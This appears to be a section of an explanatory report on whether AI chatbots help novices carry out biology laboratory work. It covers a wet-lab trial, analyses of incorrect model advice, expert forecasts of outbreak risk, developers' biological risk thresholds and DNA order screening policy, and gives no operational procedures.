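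AI also helps novices a great deal with this sort of test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The lower end of that interval is about equal to the upper end of the interval for a typical laboratory task.

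The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places the model Beam among the best on the virology test, but describes the test as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Beam took only the text questions. Of the full test's 279 questions, 172 require images, and people in a laboratory often need help with images.

Several things could explain the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. An expert who writes a test question knows which details matter, whereas a beginner may leave them out and may not recognise a wrong answer. Some of the work also depends on tacit knowledge, which a video may convey better than text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced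 that AI would have helped them.

Participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model. METR considers this one reason the trial might underestimate what AI can do outside a study. But people who used AI more, or uploaded more photographs, weren't detectably more successful at growing cells, so encouraging participants to use it more might not have changed the result.

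### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, researchers at RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio published the most informative new evidence, an analysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They focused on joining pieces of DNA, a task that begins with a choice people can make entirely at a computer.

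Only 29 people in the AI group chose materials and a method that could have worked for this task, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, which put the success rate at 21 per cent and made the physical work look like the obstacle. According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. The conversations showed that the models had often given incorrect advice.

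The 41 per cent may overstate the novices' ability, because people who chose correctly were probably more careful than the rest. The figures also cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether the internet group made the same mistakes. Still, they are good evidence that a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. The success rates for growing cells also support this. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people without AI managed it.

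A better chatbot could change the result a lot if the novices failed because of bad advice, but may change little if they failed because their hands were unskilled. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, and they expect future trials to find more uplift.

However, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that scientists use AI heavily but that it helps them less with laboratory experiments (Hall, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). Scientists already have the practical skill that novices lack, so this suggests that other factors also limit AI's usefulness in physical work, such as the time cells take to grow.

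### What a repeat might find

Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict what people can do, and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

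Some newer tests fall between knowledge and skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model has to interpret raw results from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. That is closer to what a novice needs when something goes wrong, but the model is given data that a novice would have to produce by running the experiment.

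Expert forecasts are another substitute, but they were inaccurate in this case. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result (Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the AI group. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, at 8 and 16 per cent. Specialists may underestimate how much beginners don't know.

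The same people estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. An outbreak of that size counts as mass harm in this report, but the estimate includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they learned the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

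Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 per cent of the internet group did. The median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose to 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk. This fits the threat model, since success in the laboratory does not change an attacker's access to materials or willingness to act.

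The median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues' findings suggest that these forecasts may be too low. The forecasters had overestimated AI once and may have overcorrected. They also didn't know how many of the failures came from bad advice that newer models would get right.

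### What the developers have concluded

According to METR, companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't wait for a trial like this one. They rely instead on written tests, short studies with people, and judgement. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and the "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert create a new and highly dangerous one.

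OpenAI first treated a model, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology in July 2025, while the trial was running. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice to that extent, but added the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar choice that May for Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, because it couldn't rule out the danger. The trial's weak result doesn't make these decisions wrong, because safeguards take months to develop, and a company that waited for proof of uplift would have to build them after the danger had arrived.

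Anthropic later assessed how much its models could help more capable users. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 on plans written with the model and 0.37 on plans written with only the internet, but no plan was fully workable. That June, the company wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons.

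A trial with students can't test a claim about well-resourced groups, whose members may have scientific training, as some of Aum's did. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI help for trained biologists. METR expects such trials to be considerably harder to run, because researchers would have to recruit expert teams and define success in work that has no established method.

These ratings are the companies' judgements of their own products. Outsiders generally can't test a model without its safeguards unless the company lets them. A company can benefit commercially from a high rating, which can advertise a powerful product, or from a low one, which avoids the cost of stricter safeguards. It would help if companies published the tests behind each rating in enough detail for others to repeat them, leaving out anything dangerous.

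### Checking orders for DNA

Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and everything they needed, including the DNA, all of which an attacker would have to obtain. Biologists usually order DNA from companies that make it to a customer's specification. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

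Screening orders works the same whether the customer learned from a textbook, a university course or a chatbot, including an open-weight model with no safeguards. If screening stopped nine in ten dangerous orders (a made-up figure for illustration), anyone who needed to place one would be a tenth as likely to succeed. That would more than offset even the doubtful 5.4-fold gain from multiplying the trial's result. But a refused customer can try another company, so the benefit depends heavily on how many companies take part.

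Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily, and governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screen. It also covered makers of benchtop machines that produce DNA, since people who own one don't need to order from a supplier. It did not bind private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline.

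The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a planned Biotech Act. The proposal does not bind suppliers until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on it.
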